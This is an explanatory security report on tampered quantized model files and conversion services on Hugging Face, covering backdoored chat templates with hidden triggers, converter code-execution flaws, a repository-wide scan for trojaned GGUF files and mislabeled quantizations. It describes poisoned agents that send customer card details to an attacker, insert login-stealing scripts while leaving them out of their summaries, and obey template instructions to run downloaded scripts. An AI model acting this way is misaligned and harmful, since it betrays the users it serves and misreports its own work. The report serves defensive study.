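Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models gave fewer correct answers once triggered. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they do not claim to have shown causation. Qwen3 4B mostly kept answering correctly but included the attacker's link every time, so a model's resistance to one hidden instruction is weak evidence that it will resist another.

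Wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as a date three years off. When instructed to hide the link in a part of the answer that a web page would not display, models did so 81% of the time on average. The rate was about 67% when they had to encode the link, which Llama 3.1 8B never managed.

Without the trigger, no model produced the link, and accuracy moved by an average of 1.7 percentage points at most. When the trigger is absent, the altered template gives the model the same text as the clean one, so any remaining difference is noise. Ordinary use will therefore expose an altered template only if somebody happens to type the trigger phrase and notices what the model does. With quantization attacks, the model may misbehave even without the trigger. The AgentQ model, for example, repeatedly called the attacker's tool in a test with no trigger.

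The researchers measured these success rates on prompts to which they had added the trigger themselves. The harm from a real file would also depend on how often users typed the trigger phrase. A common phrase would affect more users but also give them more chances to notice the attack.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs for running models. Triggered accuracy was between 2.0% and 9.8% in every combination, and they conclude that switching programs gives no protection. The Ollama result is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's guide, according to which Ollama by default uses a file's template only to select one from its own list. An attacker targeting Ollama users may also have to upload the altered template as a separate file, where it is easier to see. The individual rates need some caution, because for Llama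 3.1 8B on llama.cpp, the link appeared in 85% of answers in one of the paper's tables and 58% in another, for what seems to be the same test.

### When the model can act

An altered template can do far more harm than producing a wrong date when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks with software tools. Fogel and colleagues connected a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B to browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs, the agent sent the test customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three runs with a task that never reached the checkout.

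The researchers did something similar with OpenHands, a platform for AI coding agents. When the developer used a common phrase about preparing a program for release, the agent did the work but inserted a script that stole login data from anyone who opened the finished application. This happened in all five runs with the phrase and in none of the five without it. The agent did not mention the script in its summary. These demonstrations were small and used invented data, but they were fairly realistic because the researchers did not modify either program.

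On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's low rate probably overstates its resistance, because it often ran out of tokens while reasoning and, unlike the other two models, did not receive the exact details needed for the tool call.

Existing defenses against hidden instructions did not help much. Most mark or restrict text that arrives from outside, such as an email or a web page, but the template puts its instruction in the system message. On Agent Security Bench, another test, one defense cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks. Two other defenses barely changed the attack's success rate.

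Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a record for one of the files, on which the site's scans raised no warning. Fogel wrote in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (February 2026) that the number of altered templates in real circulation was an open question. There are at least some, since the uploader in the case Düzgün described rewrote templates to help spread a trojan.

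### An older flaw that let templates run code

None of these attacks runs the attacker's code on the machine that loads the model. An older flaw, CVE-2024-34359, did allow that in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package read the chat template from the model file and ran it without a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates the template from the rest of the computer. A malicious template could therefore execute commands with the user's permissions, exposing files and passwords as well as the model's answers.

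Patrick Peng discovered the flaw, which became public in May 2024 with a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10. Safety's *PyPi* (2024), an entry in a database of flawed Python packages, lists version 0.2.72 as the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw in May and found a working demonstration but no actual attacks, as recorded in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024). The same mistake has since turned up in SGLang, where versions before 0.5.11 ran templates without a sandbox in a feature that ranks documents, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026).

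Users can fix this kind of vulnerability by updating the program. An update does not stop a template that changes the instructions given to the model, because such a template uses only conditions and text insertion, which legitimate templates also need. A fully updated copy of llama-cpp-python would still run it.

### What a re-packager risks

An attacker who uploads a poisoned copy of a popular model from a new account has almost nothing to lose. If someone notices and the account is removed, the attacker can start again under another name. The difficulty is getting people to download a model from an unknown account.

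An established re-packager could reach far more people but would risk much more. A proven attack would probably endanger bartowski's LM Studio sponsorship and research job, while someone who stole the account would risk neither.

The risk also depends on what evidence the attack leaves. An altered template is easy to make but highly incriminating, because the file contains both the trigger and the instruction in readable text. An attacker can disguise them, but comparing the template with the developer's will still show the change. Even if the uploader deletes the repository, everyone who downloaded the file still has the evidence.

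Tampered rounding is much easier to deny, because untampered copies of the same model can also differ. A re-packager confronted with odd weights could blame a bug or a compromised tool, and might be right. In QuRA's threat model, the attacker hides code in a quantization tool or service, so the re-packager who publishes the file may be as much a victim as the people who download it.

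## Security reviews of conversion services

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how the company ran its own code inside Hugging Face's safetensors converter, a service meant to make models safer. Trail of Bits had reported the underlying weakness almost a year earlier.

### Why a converter has to open the unsafe file

A converter normally turns a pickle file into safetensors by running the instructions in the file, collecting the resulting weights and writing them to a new file. The new file is safe to load, but any malicious instructions in the original have already run on the machine that did the conversion.

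Most of this danger is avoidable, because PyTorch's loading function has a setting, weights_only, that makes it reject any instruction outside a short approved list. A one-line change added the setting to llama.cpp's conversion script on March 11, 2023. In *use weights_only in conversion script*, deepdiffuser (2023) explained that the script would then load only tensors, simple values and dictionaries. PyTorch left the setting off by default until version 2.6, according to its *BC-Breaking Change*, so until then other developers had to know that it existed.

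### What Trail of Bits found in 2023

Nine days after the llama.cpp change, two Trail of Bits consultants began a week-long review of the safetensors library. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, had hired them, and they also reported to Hugging Face and Stability AI. The full report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings. Three are rated medium severity, three low and three informational. The tenth, which concerns the conversion script, is rated "undetermined".

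The script loaded PyTorch files without the restriction, so a malicious model could run any code on the machine converting it. Dahlgren and colleagues judged this easy to exploit, but they couldn't rate its severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own site, or with what protections. They could presumably have asked, since one of the people they were reporting to worked at Hugging Face. The script was already running there, and Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, traced the hosted converter's first recorded use to November 7, 2022.

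The reviewers recommended warning users in the documentation not to run the script on untrusted files in the short term, and turning on restricted loading or removing the script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, but the script still loaded files in the same unsafe way when Trail of Bits marked the finding as resolved in April 2023.

The prompt also advised people who did not trust a file to use the hosted converter instead, which protected their own computers but steered the most suspicious files toward the service. This was deliberate, as an old Hugging Face documentation page, *What is safetensors?*, told users that a bad file would harm the site rather than their computers, and added, "we're equipped with dealing with it". Sending dangerous files to a central machine is sensible if that machine is well isolated and contains nothing worth stealing.

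EleutherAI's public announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, was more reassuring than the report. It stated that the review had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, which was a fair judgment of the file format. But the finding about the converter did concern arbitrary code execution, and the reviewers had not determined its severity.

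### How HiddenLayer got inside the service

A user enters a repository's name into the hosted converter. The service downloads the PyTorch file, converts it and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can request this for any public repository. At first, the pull requests came from the requester's account. Casey and colleagues report that in March 2023 Hugging Face began sending them from a dedicated account, SFconvertbot, which made them look official.

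HiddenLayer read the converter's published code and found that it still used unrestricted loading. The researchers put a harmless command in a PyTorch model and tested it on their own copy of the service. The command ran, but the conversion then failed because the new file's size differed too much from the original's. The size check ran after the unsafe load and in the same program, so the model's code could disable it, or any other check placed there, before it ran.

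The researchers then submitted a model to the live service, which converted it and opened a pull request. They also had a model's code send a request to a web address they controlled, and the request arrived. Code from a submitted file could therefore run on Hugging Face's service and send information out.

The service needed SFconvertbot's access token, a kind of password for software, to open pull requests. In the published code, the program that loaded the models also held this token. An attacker could have copied it and proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name. HiddenLayer showed that this impersonation was possible but did not take the token.

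An attacker might also have altered the service so that it tampered with every model it converted afterwards. HiddenLayer tested this in a separate program on Hugging Face that ran whatever code a user entered. The researchers replaced one of the program's functions, and the replacement was still there after they refreshed the page. On the conversion service, the obvious function to replace would have been the one that saves converted files.

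To have a private repository converted, users had to give the service their own tokens, which added another risk. HiddenLayer's press release *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) warned that any of these tokens might have been stolen. A thief could then have read all the private models and datasets available to the token's owner.

| Possible attack | HiddenLayer's evidence |
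| --- | --- |
| Running code on the live service | Demonstrated |
| Sending information out of the service | Demonstrated with a test request |
| Taking the bot's token | Inferred from the published code |
| Proposing changes to any repository as the bot | Inferred, since it requires the token |
| Altering models that other people convert later | Demonstrated only in a simplified test program |
| Taking users' tokens | Inferred |

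The inference about the bot's token is strong, because code running inside a program can usually read that program's credentials. The evidence about later conversions is weaker, because refreshing a page doesn't restart a service, and a restart would probably have removed the change. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* reported that the researchers had used a local copy rather than the live service, but HiddenLayer's post describes tests on both.

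HiddenLayer reported no abuse, but the only converted model for which it mentions finding no sign of compromise is a popular Google image classifier. The company also asked whether somebody had got into the service earlier. The converter had been running for 15 months by then, so the lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring.

### How far a false proposal could have spread

Casey and colleagues examined the conversion bot's pull requests across 35,094 repositories and found that owners had merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. These figures don't support HiddenLayer's claim that owners widely accepted the pull requests without dispute, although the share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues also read the 27 pull requests with at least two human comments. A common concern was whether the new file worked, and some developers had received corrupted files or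 models that performed worse.

The 905 models cited in HiddenLayer's press release are all the models that Google and Microsoft had on the site, but the two companies had accepted the bot's changes for only some of them. Downloads are a better measure of the potential harm, because a few accepted changes could have exposed many people. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most-downloaded models, those with an accepted change had 16.3 million downloads in a single month.

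Users could also receive a converted file that the repository's owner had never accepted. The Hugging Face page that recommended the converter showed how to load a model from an open pull request. Around the end of 2023, Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, began doing this automatically. According to *Make using safetensors files automated*, when a user requests safetensors and the repository has none, the library checks for an open pull request that contains them. If there isn't one, it triggers a conversion by the service, waits, and loads the result.

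The library now accepts an existing proposal for a public model only if SFconvertbot opened it. This protects against other accounts but would not stop someone who had the bot's token. Such an attacker might have reached some users without persuading any repository owner to accept a proposal, a route HiddenLayer does not discuss. The malicious file would still have been in safetensors format, so it could have contained altered weights but not code that ran on loading. The library also passes the user's own token to the service if the user has supplied one, so people may have shared a token with the converter without visiting its page.

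### What Hugging Face fixed

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Neither HiddenLayer's post nor Security Boulevard's article quotes a reply. By June 2024, a copy of the service in another user's account included restricted loading, so Hugging Face had probably fixed its own version by then. Casey and colleagues noticed a spike of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, and guessed that it followed a security update, though they found no direct evidence of one.

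In March 2026, the hosted converter's code used restricted loading. Hugging Face was still maintaining the service, and an employee had edited the script about two months earlier, according to its file list. The script now reloads each new file and compares every saved tensor with the one it originally read, which should catch many accidental errors. This comparison would not stop an attacker whose code was already running in the same program, as HiddenLayer showed by bypassing the size check.

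The script still opens the untrusted file and uploads the result in the same process, using the same credentials. If someone found a way around restricted loading, they might again be able to access the token. Opening files in an isolated process with no token or internet access, and uploading the results from a separate process, would be safer.

In April 2024, Hugging Face's program for serving language models also stopped converting pickle files unless the user explicitly allowed it (Narsil, 2024, *Pickle conversion now requires `--trust-remote-code`*).

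The copy of the conversion script in the safetensors library got less attention. *Free Hugs*, a study of Hugging Face by the security company Checkmarx, later found that this copy still used the ordinary loading function and that a command-line option skipped the script's warning. An attacker could include that option in a command on a model page, and a user who pasted the command would never see the warning. Checkmarx advised readers never to rely on a conversion tool to make a suspicious model safe.

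The two copies had probably diverged because few people were keeping track of both. In September 2025, Cyrilvallez (2025), a developer of Hugging Face's libraries, brought a change from the hosted script into the library's copy and admitted having thought the script existed only on the service. Another developer, Narsil, objected to distributing the script more widely because it had known gaps.

Restricted loading also leaves other routes of attack open. Zero Day Initiative's advisory *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a separate conversion function in Transformers that inserted user-supplied text into Python code and ran it without proper checks. Converting a malicious model could therefore run an attacker's commands. A converter has to guard against every part of a model that it processes, not only the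 weights.

### Hosted conversion in 2026

Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* calls the hosted converter the easiest way to convert a model. The service now matters mainly for older models, since most new ones already come as safetensors, but it was important during the transition. In Casey and colleagues' sample of 1,032 older repositories, merged proposals from the converter made up 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files.

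People who want a smaller model are more likely to use a hosted GGUF tool such as GGUF-my-repo, which neither Trail of Bits nor HiddenLayer covered in these reviews. It should be less exposed to the pickle problem, because most models it receives are already in safetensors format and llama.cpp's script adopted restricted loading early. It still has to read configuration files, tokenizers and weights from strangers, and a bug in the code that parses any of these could let an attacker compromise the service.

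GGUF-my-repo updates llama.cpp every six hours, so a fix to the project should reach the service within about that time. A malicious or broken change would reach it just as quickly, before many outsiders had looked at it. Users who quantize at home with an older release get fixes later but have more time to hear about a bad update.

Individual users also run converters on Hugging Face. *SDXL Model Converter*, for image models, requires a token with write access if the user wants the result uploaded to Hugging Face. A write token lets its holder change the user's repositories, so the user has to trust a stranger's program with much more than the model being converted. Revoking the token afterwards limits the damage but can't undo changes already made. *Universal Model Weight Converter* carries a warning to upload only trusted files. Following this advice protects the operator, but it makes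 the tool least suitable for untrusted files, which most need converting.

### Flaws in quantization and loading tools

An attacker can target a quantization tool without using pickle. In 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed that Ollama's built-in function for quantizing models could leak the contents of a server's memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity rating of 9.1 out of 10. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post that an AI agent wrote for the security researcher Matt Suiche's blog, explains how the flaw works.

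A GGUF file records the size of each tensor, and Ollama's quantization function used that size without checking it. In the post's example, the recorded size is 8,192 bytes, but the file contains only 256 bytes of data for the tensor. The function still processes 8,192 bytes. The other 7,936 come from the program's memory, which could include passwords or another user's conversations. Ollama stores these bytes in the new model as if they were weights. The attacker then has the server upload the model to a registry they control and recovers the data from it.

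The post is somewhat inconsistent about where the leaked bytes come from. Its sample code suggests that they are left over in newly reserved memory, but that part of Ollama is written in Go, which clears such memory first. Elsewhere, the post describes the program reading past the end of the data it loaded, which is more plausible.

An attacker needed network access to the server but no password. The post estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. That is roughly twice the figure Patodiya cites, so the true number is uncertain. People who ran Ollama on their own computers and kept it off the network were not exposed this way. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

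According to the post, llama.cpp was not vulnerable to this attack because its GGUF reader compares each requested read with the number of bytes left in the file. Ollama's developers had rewritten the reader in another language without this check. A conversion service built on llama.cpp should therefore not have been exposed to this leak, although a similar one would be serious for any service that keeps users' tokens in memory.

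llama.cpp's own loaders have had memory errors too. In 2025, its maintainers fixed CVE-2025-49847, in which an overlong entry in a model's vocabulary could overwrite nearby memory, and CVE-2025-53630, in which very large sizes in a GGUF file could make the program read or write outside the space it had reserved. Errors of this kind can crash a program and sometimes let an attacker run code, so anyone who opens files from strangers all day, as a busy quantizer or a public service does, has good reason to install updates promptly.

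### Is one service easier to secure than thousands of converters?

Defenders of central services can point out that Hugging Face can protect all its users by fixing its converter once, while thousands of people who convert models on their own machines each have to update. The Ollama leak supports this argument, because a patch was available but every exposed server stayed vulnerable until its owner installed it.

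Trail of Bits delivered its final report in May 2023, but the converter was still loading files unsafely in February 2024. The eventual fix added one setting to one line of code. llama.cpp, which many volunteers rely on, had made the same change before the review started. A central operator can protect all its users with a single fix, but they remain exposed until it makes one.

Hugging Face's fix also did not reach every copy of the service. Hugging Face users can duplicate a hosted program into their own accounts, and a duplicate made before the fix keeps the old code. In mid-2024, three such copies still loaded files without restriction. Private copies are harder to trace. In a forum thread, *bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*, a user describes cloning the converter's code and modifying it to run without uploading anything. That user would have to notice the security fix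 and add it by hand.

Individual converters get some protection too, because PyTorch has restricted loading by default since version 2.6. Many old scripts therefore become safer when their owners update PyTorch, even if nobody edits the scripts. A break-in at one volunteer's computer would also affect far fewer repositories than a hijacked SFconvertbot could. The bot's Hugging Face profile page, *Safetensors convertbot*, has shown 51,307 contributions, up from the 42,657 that HiddenLayer counted.

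On balance, a central service is the better choice for opening dangerous files, provided it isolates them and keeps its credentials elsewhere. Hugging Face had not done this in 2024, and its published script still doesn't separate the two.

Fixing a service also does not repair the files it has already produced. HiddenLayer urged owners to check their repositories for tampering, which is fairly easy with safetensors because an untampered conversion leaves the values unchanged. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories in their sample that had used the converter still had the original PyTorch files, so their owners can load both versions, with restricted loading turned on, and compare the values. A quantized copy from a compromised service cannot be checked as simply, because quantization itself changes the values.

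## What scans and user reports have found in published files

On November 26, 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files. Of 3,273,389 repositories, 226,310 held GGUF files, and five of these were malicious. The scan is the best evidence so far of how often published quantized files carry hidden programs or altered templates. It did not run any models, so it could not detect bad behavior trained into the weights.

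### How the scan worked

The GGUF files totaled 2.56 petabytes, far too much for one researcher to reasonably download. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Düzgün's scanner downloaded only the start and end of each file from Hugging Face.

The start of a GGUF file contains the chat template and the tensor table, so a program can read both without reading the weights. It can then use the table to calculate where the last tensor ends. If the last tensor ends 5,500,000,000 bytes into a file that is 5,511,470,000 bytes long, the extra 11.47 MB can't be weights, and the last part of the file may show what it is.

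The scanner also analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them. That is about two and a half per GGUF repository, so in many repositories it must have checked more than the first file, the only one whose template Hugging Face displayed in 2025. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and excluded samples that others had uploaded for security research.

### The Mir2k files

Two of the five repositories belonged to Mir2k, an account only four days old. Each file had a Windows trojan after its last tensor. The trojan is 11.47 MB, most of it a bundled copy of Tor, which hides the attacker's location. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it steals browser passwords, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, can record the keyboard, screen and webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It also marks itself as critical to Windows,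 so ending its process crashes the machine.

Mir2k made the program hard to spot in two ways. In the file based on a Qwen model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other file, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates on November 22 and 24, so nothing could start the trojan at first. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates twice. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the first version worked only if the model was in one specific folder, while the second searched all of the user's files for it. With either version, the model began every answer with a line of commands. Loading the model or chatting with it did no harm, but a user who pasted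 that line into PowerShell, the Windows command program, would unpack the trojan and run it.

The delay probably helped the files look normal while they gathered downloads, but it also left Mir2k with fewer victims, because anyone who downloaded a model before November 26 got the trojan without the template that led users to start it. The five repositories together had 1,502 downloads when scanned and 2,428 a day later, and nearly all of the increase came from Mir2k's two. About 1,000 of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads therefore happened before the scan, many of them probably while the templates were still clean.

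### Did Mir2k pose as a re-packager?

Mir2k called one repository Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. An account named huihui-ai publishes models whose refusals it has removed, under names such as Huihui-Qwen3-1.7B-abliterated-v2. Re-packagers usually add "-GGUF" to the original name when they convert a model, so a visitor would naturally have taken Mir2k's file for a conversion of huihui-ai's work. The name alone is not evidence that the weights came from huihui-ai. The name of the other repository, Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF, does not include a credit to another publisher.

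Honest quantizers have tried to make the names of quantized models more informative. In early 2025, bartowski began putting the original author's name before the model's to show whether, for example, Qwen had released a "Qwen2.6" or somebody had fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and renamed it. This helps readers who already trust bartowski, but an attacker can just as easily add another author's name.

Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B and gemma-4-27b. Düzgün suspects that they were meant to hold malicious files once the expected models came out. But at least one name referred to an existing model, Llama 4 Scout, which Meta had released in April 2025. Empty repositories also do not prove malice. Before Qwen released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026, another uploader created *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, stated that it held no weights yet, and promised a real conversion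 rather than "a renamed or unrelated checkpoint".

### The timdedid files

An account called timdedid published the other three repositories on November 21 and 22. They held identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, under names that advertised it as uncensored and suited to cybersecurity. One name also gave the wrong version of Qwen, "qwen3.8".

The template in these files added a false system instruction if the user's latest message contained two common words that begin many questions. Under this instruction, any agent with access to PowerShell was to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. The files themselves contained no hidden program. The method closely resembles the laboratory template attacks of Fogel and colleagues. Düzgün could not recover the script, so he does not know what it would have done.

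The timdedid attack needed no help from the user beyond connecting the model to an agent that could run commands, but it depended on more conditions than Mir2k's did. The model also had to follow the instruction correctly, and people are less likely to choose such a small model for agent work than for chat. The three repositories had 482 downloads in total, and nothing published so far shows how many of those users had an agent connected.

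### Removal, and the copy on Ollama

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on November 27. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaking its content policy. The files had therefore been available for up to a week. Faisal also reports a later count of 2,807 downloads, so the total kept rising after the scan.

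The model remained in Ollama's library after its removal from Hugging Face. On November 29, Cornelißen found a timdedid model there with 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash in Ollama's records, which Cornelißen could check without downloading the model, matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. The match shows that the GGUF file, including its built-in template, was the same, but not which template Ollama would apply, since the program can use a separate one.

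Hugging Face's routine checks were poorly suited to detecting either attack. Cornelißen points out that its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights takes about 5.5 GB at Q4_K_M, which is too large to be scanned. A quantized copy of Qwen3 1.7B could fit under the limit, but a virus scanner would find only a template with some extra text, not a program. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

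Düzgün's headline misleadingly refers to more than 2,400 "victims". The post itself acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Even a person with the armed Mir2k file was safe unless they ran the command, so the number of infected computers could be far below 2,428. Nobody has published an estimate of how many computers were infected.

### One malicious repository in 45,000

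Five malicious repositories among 226,310 is

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.0022%, or about 1 in 45,000.

This figure is a lower bound on the share of GGUF repositories that somebody has tampered with. The scan looked for hidden bytes and suspicious templates, so it would have missed a model trained with Egashira's method to write insecure code, or a file with rounding chosen as in QuRA. Both attacks leave the file's structure and template normal.

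The scan could also miss a program stored among the weights. Local Model Watch describes one such hiding place, which Düzgün demonstrated in the laboratory. Q8_0 stores weights in blocks of 32, with one byte for each weight's code and one scale for the block. If the scale is zero, every weight in the block comes out as zero whatever its code, so the 32 code bytes can hold other data. Mir2k's trojan would need about 360,000 such blocks, or 11.5 million weights, which is roughly one weight in 800 in a 9-billion-weight model. A scanner that reads only the start and end of a file would miss it.

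The rate also depends on when the scan ran. Both accounts uploaded their files within the six days before it, so the same scan on November 20 would have found none of the five. The scan would also have missed any malicious file that Hugging Face or the uploader had already deleted. All five repositories came from two accounts, so one more attacker with a few uploads could have doubled the count.

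The rate also varies widely between kinds of model. All five repositories advertised uncensored or "abliterated" versions. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of models without their safety training, which would make the rate for these models about 1 in 1,600. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models had tags such as "uncensored" in July, which would make it about 1 in 1,300. The dates and definitions don't match exactly, but people who look for these models seem to face something like 30 times the overall rate. They are also less likely to get a file from the original developer, because developers rarely publish uncensored versions.

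The scan covered all the public GGUF repositories of four major re-packagers (bartowski, mradermacher, Unsloth and lmstudio-community), and none was among the five malicious ones. These accounts supply a large share of downloads. Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files alone had over 5.1 million downloads in five days, about 2,100 times the total for the five malicious repositories. A typical download is therefore much less likely to be malicious in these particular ways than a random repository.

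Scans that count different things have produced much higher figures for unsafe models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1 model in 80. Protect AI's count covers the whole model library and includes anything suspicious, whereas Düzgün counted only GGUF models judged malicious after a manual review.

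### Fake releases are a different problem

Some of the best-known malicious repositories did not contain repackaged models. On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer found one called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the uploader copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The harmful code was in the script rather than the weights, and the attack did not involve quantization.

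The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

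An impersonator poses as the developer, and visitors can usually detect this by checking the account name. OpenAI, for example, does not publish its models as Open-OSS. Visitors to a re-packager's page already know that someone else made the copy, but they need to know whether that person changed anything. The account name doesn't help them determine this unless they have another reason to trust its owner.

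HiddenLayer also traced a nearly identical script to six repositories from an account called anthfu. Five had "GGUF" in their names, including one that offered an uncensored model, so they looked like ordinary community conversions, but the malware was in a separate script. GGUF files do not need a script to load in llama.cpp or LM Studio, so a user could avoid this attack by not running any script that came with the model. A scan limited to GGUF headers, templates and file endings would not flag such a repository as malicious.

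Other impostors have relied on the trust_remote_code setting, which lets a model repository supply Python code that runs during loading. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories that posed as small Qwen2 test models, installed cryptocurrency miners and in some cases gave the attacker control of the machine. The most popular had 28,412 downloads but contained no model. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after a complaint, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security, which found them, estimates that the operator's main wallet received about $5,000.

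In November, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model containing a program that steals login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds later and leaked its keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 related repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of other victims. None of these cases is evidence of how trustworthy quantizers are, although headlines about "malicious models" often make the two sound like the same problem.

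### The AtomicChat file labeled Q4_K_M

Files without malware can still be mislabeled. In August 2026, AtomicChat, which makes a program for running models, published quantized copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A Reddit user objected that the file labeled Q4_K_M consisted mostly of IQ2_S tensors, which use between two and three bits per weight. According to Daily News' *Reddit User Exposes Potentially Mislabeled GGUF Model Quantizations by AtomicChat*, the user complained that the file was suspiciously small and that its metadata gave the type as IQ2_S.

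AtomicChat's model card largely confirms the technical part. By August 29, AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* explained that the company names each file after the standard type closest to its average number of bits per weight, so that other software can recognize it. The file averages 4.27 bits. The card gives this breakdown:

| Part of the model | Quantization type | Share of the file |
| --- | --- | ---: |
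| Lookup table for short word sequences | Q5_1 | 41% |
| Two of the three main groups of expert weights | IQ2_S and IQ3_S | 29% |
| The third group of expert weights | IQ4_NL | 24% |
| Everything else | Q8_0 | 5% |

None of these parts uses Q4_K, the type that normally makes up most of a Q4_K_M file. The parts at IQ2_S and IQ3_S take up 29% of the file but contain nearly half of the model's weights, because these types use so few bits per weight. The lookup table raises the average bits per weight; without it, about 126 billion weights take 54.5 GB, or roughly 3.5 bits each.

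The label also doesn't follow AtomicChat's stated naming rule, under which the file should have been called IQ4_XS. A normal Q4_K_M file averages about 4.9 bits per weight, while IQ4_XS, another standard type, is nominally 4.25.

Its quality is close to what that name would suggest. Quantizers often measure quality by KL divergence, which shows how much a copy's predictions differ from the full-precision model's. A value of zero means the predictions are identical. The table compares AtomicChat's figures with those in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

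| File | Size | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| AtomicChat, labeled Q4_K_M | 92.9 GB | 0.084 |
| Unsloth, IQ4_XS | 93.7 GB | 0.084 |
| AtomicChat, labeled Q5_K_M | 110.5 GB | 0.084 |
| Unsloth, Q4_K_XL | 111.3 GB | 0.047 |

The comparison is only rough, because AtomicChat measured its files on its own sample text and warns against mixing figures from different tests. Still, the disputed file seems reasonable for its size. The file labeled Q5_K_M looks worse, because it is almost as large as Unsloth's Q4_K_XL but differs considerably more from the original. AtomicChat recommends the smaller file instead.

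Daily News presents the label as a way to make a low-precision file look like an unusually fast and compact 4-bit one. The published breakdown is evidence against deliberate concealment, though it is unclear whether it predates the complaint. The same card recommends "Q4_K_M" as the best balance of size and quality, in a list where most readers would assume the name meant the ordinary type. Many users would never see the breakdown, because Ollama automatically chooses a file labeled Q4_K_M if a repository has one.

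An honest uploader can mislabel a file by trusting the settings they typed. K-quants and most i-quants need rows of weights whose length is divisible by 256, but some rows in this model are 640 long. AtomicChat found that the quantization tool then substitutes another type without a warning. A quantizer who asks for Q6_K gets Q8_0 for about 23% of the model, and one who asks for the very small IQ2_XXS gets IQ4_NL.

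### Faulty conversions and how quickly people fix them

In April 2025, bartowski found that newly uploaded copies of the GLM models were broken because llama.cpp did not yet handle the models correctly. bartowski kept the pages up so that people could discuss the problem, but required them to request access before downloading. bartowski planned to convert and quantize the models again once llama.cpp had a working fix. This was good practice, because visitors learned about the fault before spending time on a large download. People who had already downloaded the files would have learned of it only if they returned to the page or saw bartowski's post.

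Some faults affect every re-packager's files. *Qwen3.5-35B Unsloth Dynamic GGUFs Achieve SOTA Across Nearly All Quantisation Levels* describes a chat template error that interfered with the model's use of software tools. It affected all existing quantized uploads, presumably because the uploaders had started from the same template. Comparing two re-packagers' files would not have revealed the error, because both would have contained it.

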